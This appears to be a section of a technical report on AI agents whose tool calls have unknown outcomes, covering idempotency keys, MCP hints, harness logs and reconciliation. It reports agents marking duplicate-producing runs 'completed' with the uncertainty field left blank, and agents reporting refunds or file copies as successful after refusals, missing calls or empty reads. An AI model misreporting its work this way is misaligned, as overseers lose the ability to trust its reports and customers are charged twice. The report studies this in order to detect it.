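In the standard version of LIMBO, only billing charges and one social media platform accept idempotency keys. Li also tested a version in which every write that needed a key accepted one. The four models in this experiment attached keys in 98% of runs, and their overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% after late commits and from 74% to 7% after redelivery.

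The remaining duplicates fit the theory well. In 432 retries after late commits, agents reused the original key, and none of these retries created a duplicate. In another 56, the original attempt had no key, and 68% of the retries created a duplicate. In two more, agents changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both retries created duplicates.

Li designed this experiment after registering the plan for the main study, so it is exploratory. The services are also simulated and follow their own rules perfectly, which real ones may not. But the effect is very large, and there is a clear reason to expect it. For an overseer choosing between a better model and a payments service that accepts keys, the results support choosing the service when late commits or redelivery are the main concern. Better models helped most with lost replies and misleading errors.

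### Waiting instead of using keys

An agent without a key can wait until the original request should have finished, check for the effect and retry only if it is missing. Li tested this with a program that held back each retry until a set time after the original request, plus the documented lag. Every late request took effect after 90 seconds in half of the comparison, and after between 40 seconds and two hours in the other half, where delays followed the log-uniform distribution described in the discussion of waiting times. The table gives the share of runs in which each required effect occurred exactly once, and the average simulated length of a run.

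| Policy | Fixed delay of 90 seconds | Delay from 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 39% (2.9 min) | 34% (2.8 min) |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% (3.2 min) | 42% (2.9 min) |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% (3.8 min) | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% (6.2 min) | 67% (6.1 min) |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% (49.9 min) |
| Keys on every write, attached automatically | 93% (1.5 min) | 94% (1.5 min) |

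When the delay was short and known, waiting worked slightly better than keys, so waiting is a good choice for a service that publishes a maximum delay of a minute or two. With the longer delays, an hour's wait was too short in 18% of cases, and every retry in those cases created a duplicate.

Li chose this distribution of delays for the simulation and did not measure it on real services. If nearly all of a payments company's late refunds arrive within five minutes, waiting will work much better than it does in the right-hand column. A shop that doesn't know its provider's delays can't tell which column is closer to its situation.

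### When a misleading read is worse than none

LIMBO also contains a social media platform that offers no way to look up its posts. The frontier models created fewer duplicates there than where they could read their writes back. When a write had taken effect despite an error or timeout, they duplicated it in 13% of runs if they couldn't read it back, compared with 28% with a strongly consistent read and 31% with a lagging one.

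The difference came from what the agents did next. When no read was available, they asked a human operator for help in 87% of these runs. When one was, they checked for the effect themselves in 96% of runs if the read was strongly consistent and in 89% if it lagged. They trusted the result, so a read that missed a change that hadn't appeared yet or a request still in progress could lead them to send the request again.

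This alternative may work less well in practice than in LIMBO, where the operator answers after 15 simulated minutes, can see the true state of every write that returned an error, and always reports it truthfully. A write with a 90-second delay takes effect well before the operator answers. A real shop employee who opens the payments dashboard may see the same empty list as the agent.

Reads are still worth keeping, because a strongly consistent read works very well after a lost reply. Of the agents that checked before retrying in that situation, 0.8% created a duplicate when the read was strongly consistent, compared with 13.4% when it lagged. Accurate documentation also helps. When Li deleted the statements about consistency and lag from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34%.

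### Retries outside the model's control

The software around a model can repeat a request without reporting the retry to the model. Many client libraries, which developers use to connect to a service, automatically retry after timeouts and server errors. Li simulated this with up to three retries and no added keys. The share of runs in which every effect occurred exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because lost replies led to duplicates before the model received any sign of a problem. Stripe's libraries can avoid this by generating a key and reusing it for automatic retries. A shop should turn off automatic retries for any write without such protection.

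Li also tested a guard, a program that intercepts an agent's retries. It attaches keys where the service accepts them, checks for the effect before it lets an identical request through, and blocks repeats that it can't check. It tells the model when an outcome is unknown. With MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, the guard raised the share of exactly-once runs from 59% to 76%.

With the stronger GPT-6 Sol, the guard increased duplicates from late commits from 50% to 71%. The guard told the model that the guard would verify the outcome before any identical retry. The model then asked a human for help in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and checked and retried in 88% instead of 59%. But neither the guard's check nor the model's could detect a request in flight. Li recommends that a guard attach keys silently, or state that the outcome is unknown without promising to resolve it.

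Li simulated a much better guard that could see every request in flight and suppress unnecessary retries, but it still achieved exactly-once results in only 87% of runs. Nearly all of the remaining duplicates came from redelivery of writes without keys, which no software on the caller's side can prevent. The choice of harness also made little difference, with duplicate rates between 26% and 30% for agents in three commercial harnesses and a minimal one.

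### Duplicates that agents report as complete

In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. The agent marked the task "completed" in 90% of them, and in 80% it also left blank the part of its final report for listing uncertain operations. Someone who read only those reports would have had no reason to look for a second charge or email.

The "exactly one" clause in the postcondition for order 5031 can catch such a duplicate, but only if the overseer checks late enough. Suppose the original request is still pending when an agent retries without a key. A search a few seconds later finds only the retry's refund, so the check passes, and then the original request adds a second refund. Whenever an agent retries without a key after a timeout, the overseer should count the refunds again once the original request can no longer take effect.

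## What to do when the outcome stays unknown

When an overseer has no idempotency key for repeating the request, no read that can show whether the action worked, and no published limit on how long the service can take, they can still repeat the action, carry on as if it had worked, undo it, ask the service or a person, or stop. Repeating, carrying on and undoing rely on a guess about what happened. Asking and stopping don't create a new error, but they take time and may not reveal what happened.

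### What each bet can cost

Trofimov and Novikov describe these bets with effect histories, which list events in order and separate what happened in the outside world from the information the agent's software had about it. `attempt` means the software tried an operation, `externalize` means an effect occurred in the outside world, and `observe` marks the information the software received about the outcome. `commit` means the software treats the whole task as successfully finished, and `cmp` marks a compensating action, an attempt to undo an earlier action.

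Suppose an agent has to charge a customer $45 for a replacement part and then ship it, and the charge times out. If the agent repeats the charge, this can happen:

```
attempt(a1, charge)       # agent sends the charge
externalize(a1, e1)       # customer pays $45
observe(a1, unknown)      # reply gets lost
attempt(a2, charge)       # agent sends it again
externalize(a2, e2)       # customer pays another $45
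```

Retrying an action whose outcome is unknown can duplicate its effect. If a tool can respond differently to identical calls, as tools built on language models can, the second attempt may produce a different effect instead of a copy.

If the agent assumes that the charge worked and ships the part, the history may be:

```
attempt(a1, charge)
observe(a1, unknown)
commit(Sale)              # agent ships the part
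```

There is no `externalize` line, so the customer never paid. Trofimov and Novikov call this a missing committed effect.

The agent may instead abandon the sale and refund the charge to be safe:

```
attempt(a1, charge)
observe(a1, unknown)
cmp(c1, a1)               # agent tries to undo the charge
externalize(c1, refund)   # customer receives $45 they never paid
```

Refunding a charge without evidence that it went through is an orphaned compensation. Trofimov and Novikov count it as an error from the moment the agent issues the refund, even if the charge turns out to have gone through. They make an exception for an undo function that checks for the original charge and does nothing if there is none. A payments service can build this check into its refund function, but a separate bank transfer to the customer doesn't include it.

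### Why no procedure can always finish safely

The agent can finish the sale in four ways, and each is wrong in one of the two possible situations:

| How the agent finishes | If the charge went through | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Charge again and ship | The customer pays twice | Correct |
| Ship without charging again | Correct | The shop gets no money |
| Abandon the sale and refund | The customer gets their money back, by luck | The shop pays out $45 for nothing |
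| Abandon the sale without a refund | The customer has paid for nothing | Correct |

Waiting avoids all these errors but leaves the sale unfinished. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that if the agent sees a tool only from the outside, no procedure can both finish the task and rule out the errors. The service has to provide a way to determine the outcome, such as a status query, a durably stored acknowledgement, or a safe way to repeat the request and get the original result. Trofimov and Novikov derive this limit from their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work, although Li's proof about retries without keys covers the first row.

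The limit is closely related to the two generals problem, a classic computer science puzzle. Two generals will win only if they attack together, and the enemy may capture any messenger between them. The first general proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack without a confirmation. The second sends one but won't attack without knowing that it arrived, so each confirmation needs another.

No fixed exchange of messages can solve this. If any could, there would be a shortest one, and it would contain at least one message, because two generals who never communicate can't coordinate an attack. The last message in that exchange might get lost, so its sender must attack whether or not it arrives. The other general must then attack without it too, or the plan would fail whenever the message got lost. The generals could therefore drop that message and have a shorter exchange that works, which is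 a contradiction.

An agent and a payments service are in a similar position to the two generals, because either the request or the reply can get lost. But a refund is easier to coordinate than an attack, since the two sides don't have to act at the same moment. The service can make the refund at noon and the agent can learn of it at three. If messages eventually get through, an agent that repeats a request with the same idempotency key can obtain exactly one refund and confirm it. The two generals problem rules out a guarantee that both sides will know the outcome by a fixed deadline, but they can still find out later or be almost certain by the deadline.

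### Asking the service

A status endpoint is a part of a service's interface that reports what happened to a particular request. It can be more informative than searching for the refund because it can also show that the request is still waiting or that the service rejected it. For order 5031, the harness would look up "refund-5031-a7" and might find that the service is still processing it.

A "not found" reply is harder to use because the refund request may still be in transit and could arrive a second after the status query. The reply is conclusive only if the original request can no longer arrive or the service is guaranteed to refuse that reference from then on. Otherwise, the overseer should record "unknown".

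For slow operations, a service may return a handle, an identifier with which the caller can ask about progress until the work ends. Programmers call this polling. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes how tools that follow this protocol (MCP) can do this:

1. The harness calls the refund tool and indicates that it can handle tasks.
2. The tool's server creates a task and replies with the task's identifier, a suggested polling interval and a lifetime.
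3. The harness saves the identifier to disk, so that it can continue after a crash.
4. It polls until the task's status is "completed", "failed" or "cancelled".

To address visibility lag, the Model Context Protocol proposal for this extension requires the server to withhold the task's identifier until a query for the task would succeed, even if the server's storage is eventually consistent. An early poll therefore shouldn't miss the task.

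The statuses are easy to misread. "Completed" means that the tool returned a result, but that result may be an error, such as the payments company's rejection of the refund. "Failed" covers only faults in the exchange between the harness and the server. The server has to acknowledge a cancellation request but doesn't have to stop the work, so the refund may still go through. The specification lets the harness delete its records of the task as soon as it requests cancellation, but the harness should keep them for a refund. The server may also delete an expired task, so a later "not found" doesn't prove that the refund never happened.

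A handle can also get lost. If the server creates the task but the reply with the identifier never arrives, the refund proceeds and the harness can't check on it. Trofimov and Novikov note that this moves the unknown outcome one request earlier instead of removing it. An older version of MCP had a command for listing tasks, but the extension dropped it because a server often can't determine which tasks belong to which caller. It is safer for the harness to choose the identifier itself. If the refund tool accepts "refund-5031-a7" as an argument and can later look it up, the harness can still check on the refund after losing the reply.

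### What MCP lets a tool declare

An overseer who works with many tools would like each one to state whether it supports keys, status queries and undoing. MCP offers only four optional hints, each of which is true or false. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the values that a harness should assume when a tool omits them:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
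| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open range of outside systems | True |

Of MCP's four tool hints, only `idempotentHint` bears directly on an unknown outcome. It omits the details the overseer most needs: an idempotency key, the period during which a repeat is safe, and a promise that the repeat will return the original result. None of the hints describes a status query or a way to undo an action. A tool can provide these through its own arguments and explain them in its description, but the shop then has to learn each tool's rules separately. Hints can also be false, so MCP requires a harness to distrust them unless it trusts the server they come from.

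On 27 July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov listed the tools of every server in the official MCP registry that they could reach over the internet, to see how developers use the hints. They found 98,291 tools on 4,838 servers and didn't call any of the tools. At least one hint was set on 74.0% of them, but a single publisher supplied 45.0% of all the tools and set all four hints on every one. Among the remaining tools, 52.8% had at least one hint.

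*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* gives a lower figure. In its 2026 random sample of 195 working servers, 41.2% of the 2,766 tools had at least one hint. Of these servers, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. The two studies selected servers differently, so their figures needn't match, but both found a large share of tools without hints. Even complete hints would reveal little about risk. In the census, only 3.1% of tools were marked as able to make a destructive change.

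The standard has changed since November 2025, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to the four hints in the revision of 28 July 2026. That revision moved tasks from the core standard to an optional extension, so an overseer can't assume that a server or harness supports them. The draft of the next revision lists no changes to the hints or to tasks so far. Several proposals for new hints are under discussion. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, announced a plan for two releases a year.

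Since the July revision, a harness that calls a tool over the web can no longer reconnect after a broken connection and collect the rest of the reply. It has to send a new request with a new request number. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to treat the broken connection as a cancellation and advises it to stop work as soon as practical. But the work may already be finished by then, as Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) notes. If it is, the new request can produce a second refund, because the request number identifies the message, not the refund. A refund tool therefore needs an argument for the idempotency key.

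*Cancellation* also advises a client to ignore any reply that arrives after it has cancelled a request. The harness can withhold such a reply from the model, but it should save it in the log, because a late reply with a refund number may settle whether the refund was issued.

### Undoing an action that did happen

If the service confirms an action that the shop no longer wants, the agent can try to undo it. Database researchers have used the term saga since 1987 for a sequence of steps that each have a compensating action. If a step fails, the software undoes the earlier ones, normally in reverse order.

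Compensation often fails to reverse every effect of an action. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, exceeding the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Other people may also have responded to an action before the agent undid it. If a supplier starts work after receiving an offer, withdrawing the offer doesn't undo the work.

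Retrying an action that has been undone can also give a misleading result. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) models a service in which a key can remain valid after someone has removed the effect it produced. Suppose the agent refunds order 5031, an employee reverses the refund by mistake, and the harness repeats the request with the original key. The service may return its old "success" reply even though the refund no longer exists. Once the overseer has confirmed the reversal, the harness needs a new key to issue the refund again.

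### Holding back what cannot be recalled

Nobody can recall a sent email, so the agent shouldn't send it while an earlier step is still in doubt. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and applies this rule. It handles each action according to whether software can undo or delay it:

- **Reversible actions**, such as a hotel reservation, take place immediately. If the task fails, Atomix cancels them in reverse order of dependency.
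- **Bufferable actions**, such as changes to local files, wait until the task succeeds. If it fails, Atomix discards them.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as emails and money transfers, also wait. Atomix releases them only when the task's other steps allow it to finish.

In one Atomix example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then writes a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations and deletes the unsent email. It also waits for earlier work on the same booking to finish, so that one agent doesn't confirm something that another is still changing.

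Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 30 retail tasks with GPT-4.1, an old model, and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. They counted a task as a clean success only if it left no duplicates or leftovers. Atomix succeeded cleanly in 57% of tasks, while six alternatives, including compensation without the other safeguards, did so in 0% to 7%. A seventh alternative, which restores a saved state and replays the work, reached 53%. With so few tasks, its difference from Atomix could easily be due to chance. The methods differ more on irreversible actions. In a separate test, Atomix held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

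The email result depends on someone having labelled email as irreversible. Even with staged release, the outcome remains unknown if Atomix sends the email and the mail server's reply gets lost. If Atomix has to release two irreversible actions through different services, one can succeed and the other fail. Mohammadi and colleagues treat this as an unresolved result for a human operator and don't claim exactly-once effects after a crash.

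Atomix also introduces a new way for agents to make false reports. When an agent tries to send an email that Atomix holds, it receives a reply that the email is queued. If the agent then reports "email sent", the report is false, because the email has only been accepted for sending and may never go out.

For order 5031, the shop can apply the same idea without special software. It can delay the refund email until the payments service confirms the refund. For a charge, it may be able to place a temporary hold on the customer's card first. If the outcome of that request stays unknown, any hold expires by itself, so nobody has to guess whether to undo it.

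### When to ask a person

Asking a person is worthwhile when acting on any guess about the outcome has a higher expected harm than interrupting them. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding how an agent should carry out each action, estimates the expected harm of a tool call by multiplying the probability that the call is wrong by the harm a wrong call would do. The agent can then act, verify, try the action in a sandbox, ask for clarification or approval, or decline. The method also accounts for the computation used and the burden of interrupting someone.

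In the earlier deadline calculation, a second refund cost $120 and a missing one cost $20. If *q* is the probability that the refund went through, repeating the request costs 120*q* dollars on average, and treating the refund as done costs 20(1 − *q*). If an employee can find out what happened with $6 of working time, asking is the cheapest choice when *q* is between 0.05 and 0.7. Repeating the request is cheapest below that range and treating the refund as done is cheapest above it, though the shop would still need to correct any wrong guesses.

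Higher stakes don't always justify more checking. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses when an agent should verify a stored fact before relying on it. Verification isn't worthwhile if an error would do little harm, but it can be when the potential harm is larger. If the check is imperfect and the potential harm is large enough, even a favourable result wouldn't justify acting, so the agent should skip the check and decline to act.

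The same reasoning applies to repeating a payment. Suppose the best available search leaves a 1% chance that the original went through. The average loss from sending it again is then $1.20 for a $120 payment and $1,200 for a $120,000 payment. If that risk is unacceptable, another search of the same kind is a waste of time, and the overseer should ask the payments company whether the original went through.

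A shop with many unknown outcomes has to decide which to check first. *TwinCheck* (2026) mentions a method called Verify What Matters, which prioritizes checks with high estimated downstream harm. Ranking cases by *pc* would do this for refunds. A $900 refund with a 5% chance of a costly mistake has an expected harm of $45, so it should come before a $12 refund with a 50% chance and an expected harm of $6. The ranking should leave out checks that couldn't change anyone's next step.

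The evidence that a tight budget makes agents less safe is still thin. *Safe Under Budget?* limited how much checking web agents could do and found that some completed tasks with unsafe side effects when the budget was too small. The study used small models with about 7 billion parameters, so current leading models may behave differently. But stronger agents don't necessarily take more care with the actions that most need it. Li found that agents were no more careful about repeating irreversible writes, such as emails and comments, than about repeating other writes. The shop should therefore set escalation rules in the harness instead of relying on the model's judgment.

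The harness could escalate whenever an irreversible or costly action has an unknown outcome and the service offers no safe way to repeat it. It should also escalate before a useful option expires, such as retrying with an idempotency key that the service keeps for 24 hours. If the outcomes of twenty refunds become uncertain within five minutes, an outage is a likely cause, and one alert about all twenty will be more useful than separate alerts.

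### What the person needs to see

The person who receives the case shouldn't have to reconstruct it from a transcript. For order 5031, the harness should show them:

- the intended effect, including the amount, the order and the reference "refund-5031-a7"
- each request, with its time, its key if it had one, and the exact reply or the fact that none came
- each search, with its time and whether it could have missed a completed refund
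- anything the agent did afterwards, such as a retry, a cancellation or an email to the customer
- the provider's request identifier, if there is one, and how to reach its support staff
- which next steps are safe, and when any of them will stop being available.

Asking the provider's support staff can be more useful than checking the shop's dashboard again, because they may have logs that show whether the request arrived. If they find nothing, the person should ask whether the request could still take effect, because the log entry may be late.

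The harness should also prevent anyone else from acting on the case in the meantime. If the agent hands over a refund whose outcome is unknown and another employee issues the refund manually ten minutes later, the customer may still be refunded twice.

### How to report an unknown outcome

An accurate report separates what the agent asked for, what it received, what it checked and what remains unknown. For order 5031, it might read:

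> I requested a $120 refund on order 5031 at 14:02 and received no reply. Searches at 14:05 and 14:20 found no refund, but the search can miss recent ones. I don't know whether the refund went through. I have not sent another request. Please don't issue another refund until the payments company confirms that the first cannot take effect.

When an agent doesn't know whether a refund went through, reporting "the refund failed" is as unsupported as reporting "refund issued", and more likely to cause a second payment. "There may have been a problem" avoids a false claim, but the reader still has to work out what happened and what to do next.

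The customer needs less detail. The shop can write that it has requested the refund, that the payments company hasn't confirmed it yet, and that the shop will send an update by five o'clock tomorrow. It shouldn't promise that the money is on its way.

The harness can supply much of this report. Since the agents in Li's study usually listed no uncertain operations even after creating a duplicate, the field for such operations shouldn't depend on the model's memory. When a write times out, the harness can mark its outcome as "unknown" and keep that status until a reliable read, a final reply or a person settles it. The model can explain the entry but shouldn't be able to remove it.

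Developers also have to stop penalising agents for honestly reporting that an outcome is unknown. *UndoBench* warns that if a benchmark checks only an agent's final answer, an agent that blindly repeats a completed write may pass, while one that stops safely may fail. A shop that ranks its agents by the share of cases they close creates the same incentive. It should count "unknown" as a correct answer when the evidence supports nothing stronger, and track separately how often agents give that answer when a safe retry or status query would have revealed the outcome.

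## One refund checked from start to finish, and the methods compared

The check of order 5031 begins before the agent acts. The harness writes a record that neither the agent nor a restart can erase, so that an outcome marked "unknown" stays marked after a crash.

### The record around the call

The harness makes three entries for the refund:

1. When the shop approves the refund, the harness saves the intended action: $120 on order 5031, the reference "refund-5031-a7", the idempotency key, the six-clause postcondition and a list of the refunds that already exist.
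2. Just before the request leaves, it saves the exact request and the status "sending".
3. When the reply arrives, it saves the reply before showing it to the agent. If no reply arrives in time, it saves "unknown".

If a "sending" entry has no reply after a crash, the request may have gone out. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness that writes its entries in the same order. When it restarts, it gives the model a stand-in result that reads "outcome unknown, check before repeating". It hands each entry to the operating system, so the entry survives if the program crashes. For a refund, the harness should also force the entry onto the disk so that it survives a power cut.

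A single "done" entry would not be enough, whether the harness writes it before or after the call. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of its completion. When the software acted first and saved afterwards, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, typically by repeating the action. When it saved first, recovery went wrong in 93, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. A "sending" entry avoids both mistakes because it leaves open whether the refund exists. Someone still has to check, because an effect and the record of its result remain two operations, and a crash can always fall between them (*L3M*, 2026).

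In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured what the parts of such a record contribute by injecting crashes and other faults into software that acted on a simulated alert and ticket system, with 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. In 200 tests with a crash or a repeated request, the simpler versions duplicated the effect 117 times and the full version never did. Xu then kept the record and the keys but turned off reconciliation, the step that consults the target system after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that occurred after the action took effect, the software couldn't determine whether it had happened. A shop using this version wouldn't pay a refund twice, but after such a crash it couldn't tell the customer whether the refund had been paid.

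The trials reuse only 24 cases, and the simulated system always honours its keys, so a real payments company would probably produce messier results. The full version was also slower, handling about 42 actions per second on Linux compared with 319 for the simplest version, though few support desks would notice the difference. Its evidence requirement is a more practical drawback, because it did not mark an action complete unless evidence had been saved. When Xu made evidence saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

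### Restoring an agent from before the refund

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that they can restore after a fault. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't change anything at the payments service. Suppose the framework saves a checkpoint at 14:01, the agent sends the refund at 14:02, and the program crashes at 14:03. The restored agent has no record of the refund and sends it again.

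Duplicate detection at the service may not help, because the model writes a new request after a restore. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated bank that recognised repeated transfers by their reference. After each of ten restores, the agent made up a new reference and the bank paid twice. The bank never paid twice in ten runs without a restore. Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, which is meant to make its output repeatable, doesn't reliably stop it from changing the reference, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

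Restoring can also make a manager's one-time approval usable again. In the same study, a service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again in both attempts, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

Wu and colleagues found effects missing from the restored state in only 40 of 1,735 benchmark runs, but few of the tasks changed anything outside the agent's own environment. An agent that issues refunds all day would run this risk far more often.

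The remedy is to keep the harness's record outside whatever the checkpoint restores. After a restore, the harness first reads the record, then notifies the model that a request for order 5031 went out at 14:02, and replaces any new key or reference with the saved one. Zheng and colleagues propose a more flexible design in which a second model compares each new call with the logged ones and returns the old reply if the new call means the same thing as one of them. They haven't built it, and the second model could get a comparison wrong. For refunds, matching on the saved task is simpler and easier to test.

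### Durable workflow engines

A durable workflow engine runs a process as a series of steps and saves each step's result, so it can continue after a crash without repeating finished work. This removes much of the checkpoint problem, but calls to outside systems can still be repeated. Temporal, a widely used engine, records a step in its history only when the step returns or produces an error, according to its *Activity Definition*. If a step never reports back, the engine retries it. If a crash came after a refund succeeded but before the step reported back, the engine would send the refund again, and only an idempotency key would prevent a second payment.

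By default, AWS reruns an interrupted durable step, which suits calls that accept an idempotency key. For card charges and one-off text messages, AWS recommends running the step at most once, and developers who want a single attempt overall must also turn off retries. With both settings, the shop knows after an interruption that there is at most one refund, but it may not know whether there is one. *Agent libOS* (2026) blocks automatic repeats in this case until reconciliation supplies enough evidence.

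*LogAct* (2026) points out that engines such as Temporal assume a predefined sequence of steps and predefined ways to undo them, whereas a model decides each step as it goes. A shop can get around this by letting the model request a refund and having a fixed workflow carry it out. That workflow should put the payment in its own step. Wu and colleagues describe a workflow in LangGraph, an agent framework, that paid an invoice and fetched the receipt in the same step. When the receipt failed to arrive, the framework reran the whole step, including the payment. LangChain, which develops LangGraph, advises developers to wrap side effects in separate tasks and make them safe to repeat.

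*Janus* (2026) notes that the histories these engines keep aren't built to reveal tampering or to let a third party check them, so in a dispute they have the same weakness as receipts signed by the harness.

### Reconciliation with the service's books

Reconciliation compares the shop's records with the payments company's, usually overnight. A program looks for each intended refund's reference in the company's list, then looks for the shop's record of intending each refund on the list. The second check finds refunds that nobody is looking for, such as one that an agent sent before a restore or by bypassing the harness. The list must be complete and current for the whole period.

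Records of a payment can disagree even when the agent did nothing wrong. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a shop whose payment processor, ledger, business software and bank feed are updated on each payment by messages that can arrive late, twice or never. If the "settled" message arrives twice, the second copy doesn't change the processor's status, but the ledger posts the money twice and the bank feed shows two lines. An overseer who sees only the ledger could wrongly conclude that the agent had acted twice.

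Sharma compared several fixed policies for handling such cases. The best one took no irreversible step until an authoritative query returned a final status. It made exactly the right decision in 85.4% of 321 tasks, and it got the same tasks right under all five patterns of message faults. A policy that kept rereading the ordinary records was right 54.0% of the time, but it was right under all five patterns in only 17.4% of tasks, so its success depended largely on which messages arrived. For refunds, this favours matching against the payments company's final status and using the other books to investigate differences.

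### The same report four times

The four cases below use invented times. The payments service has a search index that can lag, a strongly consistent list of refunds on each payment, and idempotency keys that last 24 hours. The agent can reach the service only through the harness. A separate program runs the checks and reports to the overseer, the support desk manager.

| Time and step | Slow index | Late commit | Refused call | No call |
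|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:01:50, before the call | Harness saves the intended refund | Same | Same | Same |
| 14:02:00, the call | Service makes the refund and replies "succeeded" | Request stalls in the service's queue | Service refuses because the shop's balance is too low | Nothing leaves the harness |
| 14:02:40, the report | "Refund issued" | "Refund issued" | "Refund issued" | "Refund issued" |
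| 14:02:45, index search | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| 14:02:46, harness record | "Succeeded" and a refund number | "Unknown", no reply in 30 seconds | "Refused" | "Intended", but never "sending" |
| 14:02:50, strong list | One matching refund | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| 14:03:00, next step | None | Repeat with the saved key; service replies that the original is still running | Fix the balance | Send the refund for the first time |
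| 14:04:00 | No change | Repeat returns the original refund's number | Depends on the balance | Check the new refund |

In the slow-index case, the strong list confirms the refund ten seconds after the agent's report. The program sends the manager this message: "The refund exists and matches the order. The search page doesn't show it yet. Don't send another." The agent's report was true, and the agent had evidence for it. Nobody knows yet whether the customer's bank will credit the money.

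The late-commit case takes longer. At 14:02:50, the manager reads: "A request went out at 14:02:00 and got no reply. No refund exists yet, but one may still appear. The harness is repeating the request with its original key. Please don't issue one by hand." The service makes the refund at 14:03:30, and the repeat at 14:04:00 returns the refund's number. A fresh list five seconds later shows exactly one refund. A plain read would have found it then too, but at 14:03:00 nobody knew whether the original request would ever take effect. The agent's report was false when written and became true 50 seconds later, so the manager should also hear that the agent had no basis for it.

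For the refused call, the harness record shows the problem at 14:02:46, and the strong list shows four seconds later that no other refund has taken its place. The message reads, "The service refused this refund because our balance is too low. The customer has not been paid. The agent reported success after receiving the refusal." The agent's report is a fabricated success under the definition used here, although the agent may have misread the reply. Once someone has topped up the balance, the harness should retry with the same reference but a new key, because the old key may return the saved refusal. Using a new key is safe only because the refusal was final.

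If the agent never made the call, the missing "sending" entry shows this at 14:02:46 as well. The manager learns that no request went out, no colleague has made the refund, and the harness is now sending it with the saved key. It is still unknown how many of the agent's other reports from that session also lack a call.

A faulty tool or service would produce a fifth pattern, with "succeeded" in the harness record and nothing in the strong list. *RECEIPT* (2026) uses the term "false return" for a call that reports success without performing the requested action. Repeating the request with the same key might return the same false reply, and repeating it with a new key could pay the customer twice if the list is wrong. The manager should ask the payments company which of its two answers is correct.

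Even in the cases settled by 14:04, the file should stay open a little longer. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) argue in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* that a final label of success or failure is justified only when nothing outstanding could change it. In their replay of fixed actions, all 150 delayed writes were marked as failures when scored at the moment the agent stopped, although every one later succeeded. They propose a list of open effects, which are operations that may still affect the outcome after the agent has finished. For order 5031, the list would contain the bank credit and, in the late-commit case, the original request. The overnight reconciliation can close both entries, or keep the bank credit open until the company reports a final status.

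### The closest experiment

No published experiment seems to have scored a checker on cases where a real delay and a fabricated success produce identical observations. Li and Liu and colleagues match the observations, but they score what the agent does next. Sharma's benchmark includes 45 pairs of cases that look identical when the agent has to decide but end differently, though none contains a fabricated report. The pairs still show why matching matters, because a policy that shipped goods at the first sign of payment ranked second for accuracy, at 65.7%, yet lost more money on the pairs than any other policy.

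Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) come closest to comparing these methods in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*. They gave seven models two tasks on a live, eventually consistent storage service, each with a 30-second deadline: copying a file to another site and deleting a file everywhere. They compared several checkers with a program that watched the service until the deadline. Without any added delay, 23 of 56 copies and 16 of 56 deletions missed the deadline.

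| Checker | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Alarms for failed calls or poor service health | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A model judge reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One read when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was too cautious to be helpful. It accepted none of the 40 successful deletions, mostly because it gave no verdict. A single read-back worked very well for copies but badly for deletions, so a shop should test read-backs separately for each kind of action. The program that watched until the deadline has no errors by definition, because its results defined the correct answers.

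In 20 of the 21 false reports on copies, the agent had read something back first. Six times it saw nothing at the target and reported success anyway, and five times it assumed the file had arrived because the transfer job had been submitted successfully. In five more cases the file arrived, but too late. The study counts those as failures, so it can't show how often a checker mistakes a slow success for an invented one.

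The study does support checking the record of calls before deciding whether to wait. In a second set of trials, the researchers withheld the agent's report until the program confirmed the result. They sent the agent back to work if it had made no valid request. Otherwise, they usually waited and checked again. All 56 copies without an added delay eventually succeeded. The researchers calculated that waiting every time would have completed at most 40 of them, because waiting doesn't help if the agent never sent a valid request. For the two models with billing data, the extra checks and retries raised model costs by 5% to 17%.

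### The methods side by side

The comparison below rests partly on reasoning from how each method works, because no direct experiment was available. "Honest error" covers an agent that misreads a reply or sends the wrong amount. The last column gives both the method's overhead and what the service must provide.

| Method | Honest delay | Honest error | Agent that fabricates | Service that misreports | Cost and needs |
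|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting the report | Establishes nothing | Establishes nothing | Establishes nothing | Establishes nothing | Free; needs nothing |
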